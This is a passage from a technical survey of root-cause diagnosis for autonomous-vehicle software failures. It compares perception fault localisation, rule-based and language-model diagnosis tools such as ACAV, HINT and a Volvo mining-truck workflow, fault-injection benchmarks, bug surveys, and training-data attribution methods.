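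ROCAS resolved only two types of accident that it attributed to perception, both by raising LAV's braking threshold, although that threshold is part of the decision function. It searches settings, not the contents of trained networks, so it could not have found an error in what a detector had learned.

### Finding the faulty module inside perception

In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace perception modules' outputs to distinguish faulty modules from those that only passed on an error. They worked mainly with Autoware, an open-source driving system in which several camera and lidar modules feed a shared list of objects. Their tool, IRCA, first compares each module's output with the objects actually present. It then replaces a suspect module's messages with correct ones, sent at the same rate,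 and runs the scene again.

Where branches merge, IRCA corrects the output of the shortest branch. If the merged output becomes correct, it investigates that branch and drops the others. Within a chain of modules, it corrects the output of the first half. If the final output is still wrong, the second half contains a fault. IRCA then checks the first half's own output, because a fault later in the chain could prevent the final output from showing whether the first half works. It keeps dividing the chain until it reaches single modules.

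This method can find two faults that contribute to the same failure. Autoware's lidar detector sometimes missed a traffic cone because too few laser points hit it, and a later validation module deleted the cone even when the detector had found it. Correcting the detector alone would not have restored the cone. IRCA identified both modules, and Autoware's developers confirmed the validation fault.

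Wang, Zhou and colleagues score IRCA with F1, which combines the share of named modules that were at fault with the share of faulty modules that were named. Across seven groups of real Autoware faults, IRCA scored 95.4% and took about three reruns and five minutes per diagnosis. For that score, any one complete chain of faults counted as a correct answer. When IRCA had to find the faulty modules in every chain, its score for the combined camera and lidar system fell from 97.5% to 78.3%. It is therefore better at finding one working repair than at finding every fault. IRCA itself had also discovered some of the faults in the answer key.

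IRCA scored 96.7% with one planted fault and 88.6% with two. The tool from Wan and colleagues, which stops at the first module whose correction works, scored 57.3% with two.

The researchers also tested IRCA on recorded Apollo drives and on a real car that had failed to detect a pedestrian standing close to a parked car. A fixed recording is enough for these tests because the failure is an object missing from perception's output, not a collision.

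IRCA assumes that each fault is enough to cause the failure by itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found no reported Autoware failure that needed two faults at once. In the example with 100 replays, about five collisions needed two faults.

### When a replay gives the wrong answer

A simulator can make perception look worse than it is. In tests by Li and colleagues, the driving system UniAD scored 0.380 for detection on real camera images. It scored 0.265 on AETHER's simulated images from the recorded path and 0.242 on those from 3 m to the side. Runs with corrected perception bypass the simulated images, but uncorrected runs depend on them. Poor images can therefore add collisions only to the uncorrected runs, which inflates the share of collisions attributed to perception.

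AETHER marks a moment as trustworthy only while the vehicle stays close to its recorded path and within 10° of its recorded heading. A truck that brakes in its lane would usually meet those conditions, but one that swerves might not.

Runs also do not repeat exactly. Wan and colleagues found that Apollo's planner ran at different positions and times in two replays of the same scene, so they could not use message numbers to choose which message to replace. They instead matched messages sent when the car had nearly the same position, speed and acceleration. This did not work for one planted control fault, where the tool identified a message up to a second away from the faulty one.

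Some corrected outputs are better than any real module could produce. For example, a simulator's data includes a pedestrian hidden behind a van. If the simulator adds her to the world model, the test will attribute the failure to perception, even though no sensor could have detected her. Engineers can prevent this by including only objects that the sensors could have detected, with realistic delays and measurement errors.

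Substituting a perfect forecast can also hide a decision fault. The truck with the 0.9 threshold keeps its speed because the forecast collision probability is 0.6, the best possible estimate at 50 m. In the simulator's script, the pedestrian stops in the lane, so a forecast taken from it would put the probability at 1. The truck would then brake, and investigators would blame the forecaster instead of the threshold.

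Even a realistic change can prevent a failure without correcting its cause. In one of the ROCAS accidents, a large truck skidded while turning on a wet road and Apollo drove into it. ROCAS found that widening Apollo's safety buffer from 0.1 to 1 prevented the collision. Feng and colleagues then read the code that used the buffer and found that the real defect was Apollo's assumption that the truck was pointing along its path, when the skid had turned it sideways into Apollo's way. When they used the truck's actual angle, Apollo stopped in time with the original buffer. The wider buffer would have left the error in place and could have made the car stop for vehicles safely out of its path.

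ROCAS and the Apollo tool both need a scene that engineers can rebuild and rerun. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) instead describes an attempt to diagnose failures in heavy vehicles from recordings alone.

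## Automated diagnosis from recordings, and how often it is right

A tool that diagnoses a failure from a recording alone cannot rerun the drive to check its answer, so engineers need to know beforehand how often it is right. They can measure that only on failures whose cause they already know.

### Planting faults to test a diagnosis

Engineers usually measure a diagnosis tool's accuracy by fault injection. They plant a known fault in working software, run the software until it fails, give the tool the recording and count how often it identifies the planted fault. In the truck, for example, they might raise the braking threshold from 0.01 to 0.9.

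Zheng and colleagues kept a test case only if the sound version of Apollo passed a scene and the faulty version failed it. They ran each case at least three times, and two experienced developers read the logs to confirm that the faulty code had caused the behaviour. Three runs leave some room for error, because a sound version that collides in one run out of ten will pass all three 73% of the time.

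This rule discards any planted fault that another function masks. It also gives each case only one known fault, so a tool could score well and still misdiagnose the truck that has both late detection and a high threshold.

A diagnosis tool's score means little until engineers compare it with guessing. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), on diagnosing cloud software, notes that one benchmark plants faults in only five services per system, so a random guess among those five is right 20% of the time. The researchers also deleted every trace of the fault-injection software from the recordings so that a tool couldn't find the fault by looking for the injector's log entries.

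Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) notes that a planted fault is often a single edit, and cites two studies in which more than 50% and more than 70% of real faults involved more than two places in the code. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) notes that tools do much worse in studies of real faults than in studies of planted ones.

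Tests on artificial faults can rank diagnostic techniques in the wrong order. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) tested seven techniques for ranking suspicious code on 310 real faults. The order reversed in 40% of the earlier comparisons based on artificial faults, and the difference was not statistically significant in the rest.

*DataTrace* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from comparing planted faults in data-processing software with ten real incidents. Three language models ranked in the same order on both sets, even though the real incidents were almost all logic errors that produced no error message, and none belonged to the planted families of fault. Ten incidents are much weaker evidence than 310, so a team should check against real failures before expecting either the score or the ranking from a planted-fault test to carry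 over.

### ACAV: fixed rules applied to a recording

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that diagnoses Apollo's accidents with fixed rules. The tool first shortens the recording by dropping stretches in which the car was far from junctions, crossings and other road users. On 110 simulated accidents, this removed 62% of the frames before impact and kept 94% of the ones that mattered. Keeping only the last eight seconds removed 54% and kept 83%.

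ACAV then plots the car's planned distance along the road against time. Every other road user appears as a block, which covers the stretch of road they occupy and the time they spend there. A safe plan is a curve that touches no block. ACAV draws the blocks twice, once from the car's own forecasts and once from where the road users went later in the recording. It then checks for five "causal events" in order:

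1. **Wrong priority prediction:** the car had marked the other road user as one to ignore.
2. **Wrong trajectory prediction:** the plan misses the forecast blocks but hits the actual ones.
3. **Improper behavioural planning:** the plan hits a block because of a risky decision, such as overtaking at a junction.
4. **Unsafe motion planning:** the decision was reasonable, but the planned speed still takes the car into a block.
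5. **Vehicle out of control:** the plan was safe, but the car did not follow it, for example because it skidded.

None of these is a perception error. If ACAV analysed the truck with late detection, the truck's own plot at 50 m would be empty, but the plot drawn from later detections would contain the pedestrian. Under the second rule, ACAV would then attribute the failure to the forecaster.

ACAV found at least one causal event in 103 of the 110 accidents, and "out of control" was among the events in all 103. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because all the accidents happened in rain or snow and a tool that always reported skidding as the cause would have done as well.

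In a more informative fault-injection test, Sun and colleagues planted eight types of fault in Apollo, two in prediction and six in planning, and collected 1,206 accident recordings. Precision is the share of the tool's attributions that were right, and recall is the share of accidents involving the planted fault in which the tool identified it.

| | Prediction faults | Planning faults |
|---|---|---|
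| Recordings | 281 | 925 |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 96.0% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 85.7% |

Accuracy is higher than recall because it also counts recordings in which the planted error played no part and ACAV did not report it. The published rates imply about 200 such recordings. A false alarm could have lowered the precision only in those recordings, so the 100% precision rests on fewer recordings than the total suggests.

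Recall was lower for planning faults because they often triggered two or three events together. For instance, when Apollo overtook in the rain, the extra speed could also make it skid. ACAV missed the planted fault in 142 recordings, though in 105 of them it identified a closely related event.

Some of the planted faults were of the kind ACAV is designed to detect. One marked every road user as ignorable, which the first rule checks for, and ACAV caught every case. When several events occurred, the researchers treated the one that lasted much longer than the others as the main cause, which favours faults that are active throughout the drive over brief ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their planted faults do not reflect real ones, but argue that the resulting accidents are similar.

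### HINT: testing one hypothesis at a time

HINT, which Zheng and colleagues published in July 2026, replaces most of the fixed rules with language models and continues the search into the source code. It also handles traffic violations and unfinished trips, which ACAV's collision rules do not cover well.

HINT first puts all the modules' messages on one timeline. It then finds when the failure happened, using rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Each rule gives a margin. If the truck must stay at least 2 m from any pedestrian and d(t) is its distance from her, the margin is

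ρ(t) = d(t) − 2,

and the violation interval is the time during which ρ(t) is below zero. In the truck's collision, this interval is only the last quarter of a second before impact. The wrong forecast came about 3.5 s earlier, so HINT has to work backwards from the interval to find it.

To reconstruct the scene, HINT next draws the lanes and everyone's paths on an overhead map, and a language model turns the drawing and the measurements into a written description.

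Another language model then lists possible module errors and picks the most promising one. Each kind of error has a prepared check that specifies which messages to compare. A module's output passes if it follows from its inputs, fits what the other modules did next and makes sense on the map. In the example of the truck with the wrong forecast, HINT might begin with the planner and find that keeping speed was reasonable if the pedestrian was about to leave the lane. It would then drop the hypothesis of a planner error and test the forecast against the pedestrian's recorded movements. HINT makes the hypotheses it keeps more specific with each round.

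Once HINT has settled on a module, it lists the tasks within it that were relevant to the failure. One language-model agent reads only the design documents and describes what a task should do. Another reads only the code and describes what it does. Keeping them apart stops the code from influencing the account of the design. Both descriptions cover the task's goal, the conditions under which it acts, its safety limits and its assumptions. HINT scores the largest difference between them as V, from 0 to 1, and calculates a suspicion score:

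S = p₀ + (V − p₀) × R_g × R_c.

Here p₀ is 1 divided by the number of tasks, R_g is the reliability of the design evidence, and R_c is the share of the relevant code that HINT analysed.

Suppose the truck's planner has 20 tasks, and the braking task has V = 0.9 and R_c = 0.9. With good documents (R_g = 0.8), the score is 0.66. Poor documents (R_g = 0.3) lower it to 0.28, just below the cutoff of 0.3, so HINT discards the faulty task. If the design documents specify a threshold of 0.9, the two descriptions agree and HINT detects no fault in the threshold.

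Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 72 cases, of which 63 were planted faults and nine were real bugs from Apollo's history. HINT named the right module for eight of the nine real bugs (88.9%). Five of the nine were in planning, so always answering "planning" would have been right for 55.6% of them. With so few real bugs, HINT's true success rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%.

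Accuracy on the real bugs fell to 33.3% when the language model had only the numerical trace and the rule monitors, without the scene description. The average diagnosis also took more than 15 steps instead of four. This suggests that the model needed the vehicles' positions on the road to interpret their speeds and distances.

In the end-to-end test, HINT had to get from the recording to the code without being told the module. The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same language model:

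| Correct answer | HINT, planted | Claude Code, planted | HINT, real | Claude Code, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class ranked first | 42.9% | 25.4% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Class in the top five | 66.7% | 28.6% | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| Function in the top ten | 81.0% | 25.4% | 77.8% | 55.6% |

A class is a unit of code that groups related functions. On the real bugs, HINT's lead in the last two rows is only seven cases to five. The 44.4% is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Zheng and colleagues give 22.2% for what appears to be the same measure.

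A gain on planted faults may not carry over to real ones. With HINT's prepared checks, Claude Code's success rate at finding the faulty function rose from 25.4% to 63.5% on planted faults but stayed at 55.6% on real ones.

The benchmark contained no perception faults, because the researchers would have needed ones they could reproduce and label reliably. HINT is therefore untested on cases like the truck with late detection. It also assumes one main faulty module per failure, and in every test case the visible failure came within five seconds of the faulty behaviour. The fixes for the real bugs are public, so they may have been in the language models' training data.

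### What tools for driving systems still lack

Shaw and colleagues found no automated tool in the research up to February 2025 able to pinpoint the lines of code that caused a driving failure. HINT has since come closer, but it ranks whole functions rather than lines, and an engineer may have to read ten of them.

Ordinary debugging tools often compare the code that runs in passing tests with the code that runs in failing ones. Shaw and colleagues explain that engineers learn little from this comparison in a driving system, because most modules run on every trip. They suggest finding the faulty module first, then using these techniques inside it. Even then, a repair may involve many lines, as a survey of real bugs that they cite found an average of 104 changed lines per fix.

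They also found that the leading causal tools look for a single most likely cause, and that most researchers published a method without the code to run it. Comparatively few studies dealt with systems already in service, where the people investigating a failure may not have built the software.

### Diagnosing mining trucks from a ticket and a recording

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (November 2026) deals with vehicles in service, the driverless trucks that Volvo Autonomous Solutions runs at mines and quarries. When one fails, someone writes a short ticket, often after the truck has stopped, so the time on the ticket can be several minutes late. The ticket may include a theory about the cause. The other evidence is a recording of several gigabytes, which is far too large to give to a language model whole.

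The diagnostic workflow first separates what the reporter saw from what the reporter suspects. It searches the logs for the last normal moment and the first error, then builds a snapshot of every subsystem at those two times and a timeline of the events around them. Conventional programs do most of this work once, and all the language-model analysts use the results. In an earlier version, each analyst searched the recording separately, and the median cost per incident was more than twice as high.

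Four analysts then work in parallel, all using the same language model but different methods:

- One builds a fault tree, which starts from the symptom and branches down through the conditions that could produce it.
- Another looks for alternatives, partly by asking where and when the problem could have occurred but did not.
- A third follows messages and function calls through the code.
- The fourth looks for recent code changes that might have introduced the fault.

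If the reporter has a theory, only a fifth analyst receives it, and that analyst must look for evidence for and against it. Every analyst must list counter-evidence or state that it found none. The workflow then merges matching hypotheses and ranks them, giving extra weight to those that several analysts reached.

The researchers tested the workflow on 12 past incidents, using the code as it stood just before each fix. They compared it with a single agent that had the same model and tools:

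| | Workflow | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right module in top three hypotheses | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Right file in top three | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Right function in top three | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

Only the workflow found the file in three incidents, and only the single agent found it in one. A difference that small could easily be chance. For what the workflow costs, engineers could run the single agent about nine times and pool its answers, but the researchers did not try this.

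*Free to Look, Free to Reason* reports that simple set-ups diagnosed cloud failures better than hand-crafted diagnosis agents, which gives some reason to doubt that elaborate workflows are worth their cost. Still, $8.69 is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, and a mining company might reasonably pay it for a modest improvement.

### Anchoring on an early theory

The workflow hides the reporter's theory to prevent anchoring, which means settling on one explanation early and neglecting the alternatives. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) measured how often anchoring accompanies a wrong diagnosis. The researchers ran six language models through 48,000 diagnoses of cloud failures and defined 16 types of reasoning failure. A separate model, GPT-5, labelled the reasoning failures in 3,073 of the runs. Anchoring and not revising a claim after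 contrary evidence were each associated with accuracy at least 15 percentage points lower than in runs without that failure.

A confusing failure could cause a model both to fixate and to answer wrongly, so this does not prove that anchoring caused the errors. The models were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may anchor less. The best of those tested put the right component and fault type in its top three only 36% of the time on one system and 9% on the other.

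One of Volvo's incidents shows how it can happen with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop, but in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control for lacking hysteresis, a margin that stops a switch from flipping back and forth. Hysteresis was missing, but from a different switch, which turned on the search for undrivable ground only below a certain speed. When the truck briefly sped up, the search turned off and the truck stopped detecting the edge.

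Like the reporter, the single agent treated the incident as a braking problem in all three of its hypotheses. The workflow's fault-tree analyst had information about the excess speed but not about the reporter's theory, and traced the speed to the terrain search. The workflow ranked this explanation third because no other analyst found it.

In another incident, only the analyst that had received the reporter's theory produced the right explanation, and both experts who assessed the results gave it full marks. In a third incident, the same analyst disproved the reporter's theory and found the real defect while doing so.

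Agreement between the analysts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a language model and a timeline. The program that builds the timeline picks out anomalies, so it can fail to record that a message is missing or that a value is within its usual range. If one of these caused a failure, the haul trucks' analysts could all overlook it, much as the lidar and camera in the earlier simulation both missed the deer. The 0.9 braking threshold is probably this kind of cause, since it is the same on every trip.

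### The right file with the wrong explanation

Shaw and colleagues separate localisation, which finds the faulty part, from explanation, which establishes why it failed and how the error spread. A tool can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, it might correctly name the truck's scoring file but wrongly report that braking was missing from the list of candidate actions. An engineer would open the right file, find braking on the list and be little closer to explaining the 0.9.

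In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, two engineers from the driving-software team judged the workflow's explanations by comparing its top three hypotheses with the actual fix. They accepted a hypothesis if it identified the defect well enough to direct a repair to the right place. One engineer accepted at least one hypothesis in nine of the 12 incidents, and the other in only four. The stricter engineer accepted nothing the other had rejected, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about how complete an explanation must be. They did not rate the single agent's explanations, so the study cannot show that the workflow explains failures better.

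In three incidents the workflow named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted any of its explanations. In one other incident, where the fix covered 17 files, the workflow named none of the right locations, but both engineers accepted its first explanation.

Automatic scoring can hide this difference. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified a file-upload service failure but attributed it to a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The answer still scored well because the scoring method counted words shared with the correct answer.

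Even a correct diagnosis may be little more than a guess. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) checks whether a model collected the evidence needed to confirm its answer. On two cloud systems, GPT-5 named the right cause without that evidence in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases. An engineer would have no good way to tell those answers from wrong ones.

The timeline may be the more dependable result. In eight of the 12 incidents, both Volvo engineers judged that it narrowed the search to the right area or did better, including two in which they had rejected every hypothesis. They had already read the fix, which probably made the relevant events easier to spot. The researchers suggest next turning each hypothesis into a simulated scenario to test whether the proposed cause produces the failure.

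## Telling coding errors from unsuitable algorithms and bad data

Suppose engineers have traced the truck's collision to perception, because the detector did not report the pedestrian until she was 25 m away. They still do not know what to repair. The detector's code may contain a mistake, or the code may be correct but the method may be unable to find a person at 50 m. The training images may have included hardly anyone who looked like her. Someone may also have set the minimum confidence for reporting a detection too high.

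### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | What is wrong | Example in the detector | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error | The code departs from its design | The software swaps red and blue in every image | Correct the code |
| Unsuitable algorithm | The code follows its design, but the design cannot do the job | The detector shrinks images until distant people are a few pixels tall | Choose another algorithm |
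| Bad data | Training examples have wrong labels or leave out the case | Almost no training images show pedestrians at dusk | Correct or add examples, then retrain |
| Wrong setting | Someone chose an unsuitable value | The software ignores detections with a confidence below 0.8 | Change the value and repeat the tests it could affect |

Sparrow and colleagues first ask whether developers coded the module incorrectly, or whether it works as designed but is the wrong kind of module. If it works as designed, they then consider the algorithm, the training data and the hardware, since a processor that is too slow would delay every detection. They warn that the remedy may be to redesign part of the system.

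Checking the code first makes sense because a coding error can make the other tests misleading. If the truck's software swaps red and blue but the training software does not, adding training images may help little, and engineers could wrongly conclude that the algorithm is unsuitable.

### What the bug surveys count

Published bug counts give some idea of which faults to expect. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, classified 499 bugs that developers had fixed in Apollo and Autoware by mid-2019:

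| Cause | Bugs | Share | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly implemented algorithm | 139 | 27.9% | Coding error |
| Configuration | 136 | 27.3% | Mostly problems building or installing the software |
| Wrong assignment, condition or arithmetic | 126 | 25.3% | Coding error |
| Documentation | 49 | 9.8% | None of the four |
| Other | 49 | 9.8% | Mostly coding errors |

The average of 104 changed lines per fix, mentioned in the previous section, applies only to wrongly implemented algorithms. Wrong assignments, conditions and arithmetic typically took 20 lines or fewer to fix.

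Planning contained 27.1% of the bugs, perception 16.6%, localisation 11.4%, prediction 1.6% and control 0.8%. The rest were in maps, drivers, tools, documentation and other supporting parts. Planning accounted for 90 of the 140 bugs that directly affected driving.

These figures do not show how often training data are at fault. Garcia and colleagues' small "data" category covers errors in data structures, such as a wrongly converted type. They also drew their sample from code changes, and a team that repairs a detector by retraining it may not change any code.

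*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The study included a category for neural-network faults, but the largest category was compatibility with particular car models (31%), followed by planning and control (26%).

A newer paper, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025), sorts 1,331 fixes made in Apollo and Autoware up to November 2023 by what the developers changed. Path planning accounted for 22.9% of the changes, the flow of data through the program for 13.6%, and configuration for 7.3%. Only 2.3% concerned the interpretation of sensor data. Path planning's share was 27.3% in Autoware but 9.2% in Apollo, so the mix may well differ in other software. The study included only fixes confined to one file, which probably excludes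 most cases where developers replaced a whole algorithm.

For robots more generally, Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024), in *ROBUST*, analysed 221 bugs in software built on ROS. Their categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Cause | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General programming mistakes | 123 | 56% |
| Building and deploying the software | 77 | 35% |
| Changes elsewhere that the code did not allow for | 37 | 17% |
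| Run-time settings | 28 | 13% |
| Timing and shared resources | 20 | 9% |
| Wrong model of the robot or its surroundings | 20 | 9% |
| Hardware or operating system | 8 | 4% |

Sorting bugs by cause requires some judgement. When Timperley and colleagues reclassified 30 of the bugs they had labelled, they found a wrong or missing label on six. A fault may also lie between two modules that each work correctly on their own. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identified 364 bugs in how robot components interact with each other, hardware or their surroundings, some due to poor synchronisation.

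### Testing the code

Engineers can compare the code with its specification. HINT automates this by checking design documents against what the code does. A specification can state exactly how the software should prepare each image and turn a trained detector's output into positions on the road, but it doesn't list the detector's correct output for every image.

Engineers can test the code more directly by comparing it with a second implementation, which the team usually has in the program it used to train the detector. They can run the same recorded images through that program and the truck's software, using the same trained model and settings. If only the training program finds the pedestrian at 50 m, the truck's code is at fault. If both miss her, the code may still be wrong, because the two programs can share a faulty library or a misreading of the specification.

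Engineers can also rerun earlier versions of the software. If last month's version detected the pedestrian, they can find the change that caused the failure by binary search, which takes about ten runs for 1,000 changes. An update may include new code, a newly trained model and new settings, so they should swap these one at a time. If the old code with the new model misses the pedestrian and the new code with the old model detects her, the new model caused the failure.

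This test can mislead when something outside the code has changed. Timperley and colleagues describe failures that appeared after an update to a compiler, an operating system or another package, although nobody had changed the failing package itself. Last month's code would then also fail on today's system, so the fault would seem to have been there all along. The researchers therefore rebuilt each faulty version in their collection with the software it depended on at the time.

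A repair should come with a test that would catch the same error again. Of the 156 fixed bugs in the collection that caused failures at start-up or while running, only 15 had such a test.

### Testing the settings

Engineers test a setting by changing one value at a time while keeping the code, the model and the recordings the same. ROCAS automates this kind of search. When the setting is a confidence threshold, engineers need to count false alarms as well as missed pedestrians. If a lower threshold finds many more people without adding false alarms, the old value was too high. If false alarms also rise sharply, the detector assigns similar confidence to people and background, and no threshold will separate them well.

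As in a substitution test, changing one thing at a time can miss a fault that has two causes. For example, the distant pedestrian may fall below both the confidence threshold and a minimum object size.

Engineers should also confirm that the program uses the value they changed. Timperley and colleagues explain that when a program looks up a parameter under a misspelled name, ROS may silently supply a default value. The truck would then behave as if someone had chosen a bad setting, but editing the configuration file would change nothing, because the fault is in the code.

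### Testing the algorithm

An algorithm that fails after training on poor data may work well with better data. Engineers can find out by training it on thousands of correctly labelled examples of the failing case and then testing it on new examples of the same kind. There are three main outcomes:

- **It fails even on the training examples.** The algorithm is probably unsuitable, though a bug in the training program could have the same effect.
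- **It succeeds on the training examples but fails on new ones.** It has memorised the examples, as large neural networks can do even with random labels. More varied data may help, or the algorithm may generalise badly.
- **It succeeds on both.** The algorithm can handle the case, so the original data are the more likely problem.

The last outcome still leaves some doubt, because a detector trained only on pedestrians at dusk may do worse when it also has to recognise cars, signs and cyclists. The team should repeat the test with the new examples mixed into the full training set.

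It also helps to check whether the algorithm receives enough information. If a camera has a 60° field of view and its images are 1,920 pixels wide, a person 1.7 m tall is about 57 pixels high at 50 m. If the detector shrinks each image to a quarter of its width and height, the person is only 14 pixels high. If people cannot find the person in the shrunken images either, more training data are unlikely to solve the problem.

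### Testing the data

Haugh and colleagues require that training data represent what the system will encounter in use and that its labels be correct and complete. If annotators leave a pedestrian unlabeled, the detector learns to treat similar people as background.

To check the labels, engineers can have people relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. If they find no errors in 300 labels, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But if only one label in 1,000 is for a pedestrian at dusk, the sample will probably contain none of them, so the audit should sample the failing case separately.

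Software can also flag labels that a trained model rates as unlikely. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) applied this method to ten widely used test sets. People who checked the flagged labels found about half of them wrong, and the paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets. Label errors in a test set can make a correct detection count as a mistake.

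Engineers measure errors by subgroup to look for missing cases. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 300 appear at dusk. If the detector misses 38% of those and 4% of the others, it misses 5% overall, an average that barely reflects the problem at dusk.

Sparrow and colleagues give an example in which all the training pictures labelled "contains a cat" show house cats or tigers. The classifier will probably do badly on cougars and jaguars. If its users need it to recognise cougars, the fault is in the training data rather than the design or the code. Testing on pictures held out from the original set would not expose the fault, because those contain no cougars either, so someone has to think of cougars and collect pictures of them.

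### Why cross-validation fails for rare events

When a detector misses too many cases or raises too many false alarms, engineers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Sparrow and colleagues explain why this is of limited help for rare events.

To learn a rare event, a system usually trains on roughly equal numbers of examples with and without it. If there are too few examples with it, developers reuse the ones they have. Suppose a team has 20 images of people lying in the road and copies each one 50 times. If it then splits the 1,000 copies into five parts at random, every part will almost certainly contain copies of nearly all 20 images, so a detector that has only memorised the images will pass when tested on any part.

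The team can avoid this by splitting the original images first and copying only those in the training parts. It should also keep all frames from one encounter in the same part. The results will then be valid but imprecise. If the detector misses two of the 20 people, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%.

Training on equal numbers of examples with and without an event makes the event seem more common than it is, so developers often penalise false alarms more heavily than misses. A detector may therefore overlook people lying in the road because the penalty is badly set, even if its algorithm and images are adequate. Sparrow and colleagues suggest trying different algorithms, sampling methods and ways of splitting the data.

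### A worked example

Suppose the truck's team tests its detector on 400 images of pedestrians 50 m away in daylight, 400 at dusk and 1,000 of empty lanes. It then makes one change at a time, starting from the original detector each time:

| Change | Missed in daylight | Missed at dusk | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 38% | 2% |
| Use the training program's code | 4% | 38% | 2% |
| Lower the confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 | 3% | 30% | 9% |
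| Correct the wrong labels on dusk images and retrain | 4% | 34% | 2% |
| Add 5,000 daylight images and retrain | 3% | 37% | 2% |
| Add 5,000 dusk images and retrain | 4% | 11% | 2% |
| Use a detector that does not shrink images, with the original data | 3% | 15% | 2% |

The second implementation gives the same results, so the team has no evidence of a coding error. Lowering the threshold recovers some of the missed pedestrians but more than quadruples the false alarms, so the threshold is not the main problem.

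Correcting the labels seems to help a little. But training starts from random values, and when the team retrains the original detector five times on unchanged data, it misses between 33% and 41% of pedestrians at dusk. A miss rate of 34% after correcting the labels could therefore be due to chance. To reliably detect an improvement of four percentage points, the team would need to train each version about nine times.

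Adding dusk images improved the results a lot, while adding daylight images barely changed them. The improvement therefore came from what the new images showed, not from the larger dataset or the retraining.

The team then tries the other detector without adding any images, and it misses only 15% at dusk. Either adding data or changing the algorithm prevents most of the misses, so the experiment cannot single out the data or the algorithm as the cause, and more test images would not resolve this.

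The team can still choose which repair to make. The second detector processes 16 times as many pixels. If that adds 0.1 s to the truck's reaction time, the truck travels another 1.5 m before braking. Collecting dusk images takes longer but does not add to the reaction time.

### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction, which can help engineers decide which labels to inspect. Its best-known method, influence functions, comes from statistics. Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Let f(x) be the detector's confidence that image x contains a pedestrian. Removing one example z from n training examples changes that confidence by approximately

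Δf(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇f(x) measures how the confidence changes when each of the model's parameters changes slightly, and ∇L(z) measures the same for the error on z. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training error at the final parameters.

For example, a model might have a single parameter, θ, which is also its confidence, and train on ten similar images of pedestrians, nine labelled 1 and one wrongly labelled 0. If the error on each image is (θ − label)²/2, training gives θ = 0.9. Both ∇f(x) and H are 1, and ∇L(z) for the mislabelled image is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. The formula predicts that removing this image would raise the confidence by 0.9/10 = 0.09, to 0.99. Retraining without it gives 1.0.

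The calculation is much harder for a real detector. If the detector has 50 million parameters, H has 2.5 × 10¹⁵ entries and would fill about 10 petabytes, so practical methods only approximate it. They also need ∇L(z) for every training example, which takes roughly as much computation as one pass through the training data. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reduces the resources needed by compressing each gradient, and averages its estimates over several trained models.

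The approximations can be poor. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) is much more accurate. It calculates how each example affected the whole training run, instead of relying on the curvature at the end, and its predictions closely match what happens when researchers remove examples and retrain. However, it has to work back through the training run for each prediction it explains. It also holds the random choices made during training fixed, so it estimates an example's effect only under those choices.

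Engineers can check any attribution method by removing the examples it ranks highest, retraining, and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number at random. Attribution ranks only examples in the training data, so it can't identify missing ones. For the classifier trained without pictures of cougars, it might rank pictures of deer or dogs highest, and an engineer could spend days checking labels that are all correct.

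### CorrectAD: retraining on scenes that resemble the failure

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automates turning failures into new training data. It deals with end-to-end systems, in which one trained network turns camera images into a planned path, and defines a failure as a planned path that would have hit something.

A language model that can interpret images first classifies the failure as foreground, background or weather. The researchers derived these categories from experts' descriptions of 27 failures. The model then writes a more detailed explanation and a description of the training data needed, such as "dimly lit scenarios with blurry or unclear road markings". It finds similar scenes in the existing data, and a video generator uses their layouts to produce new, labelled scenes. The researchers then retrain the driving system on the old and new data together.

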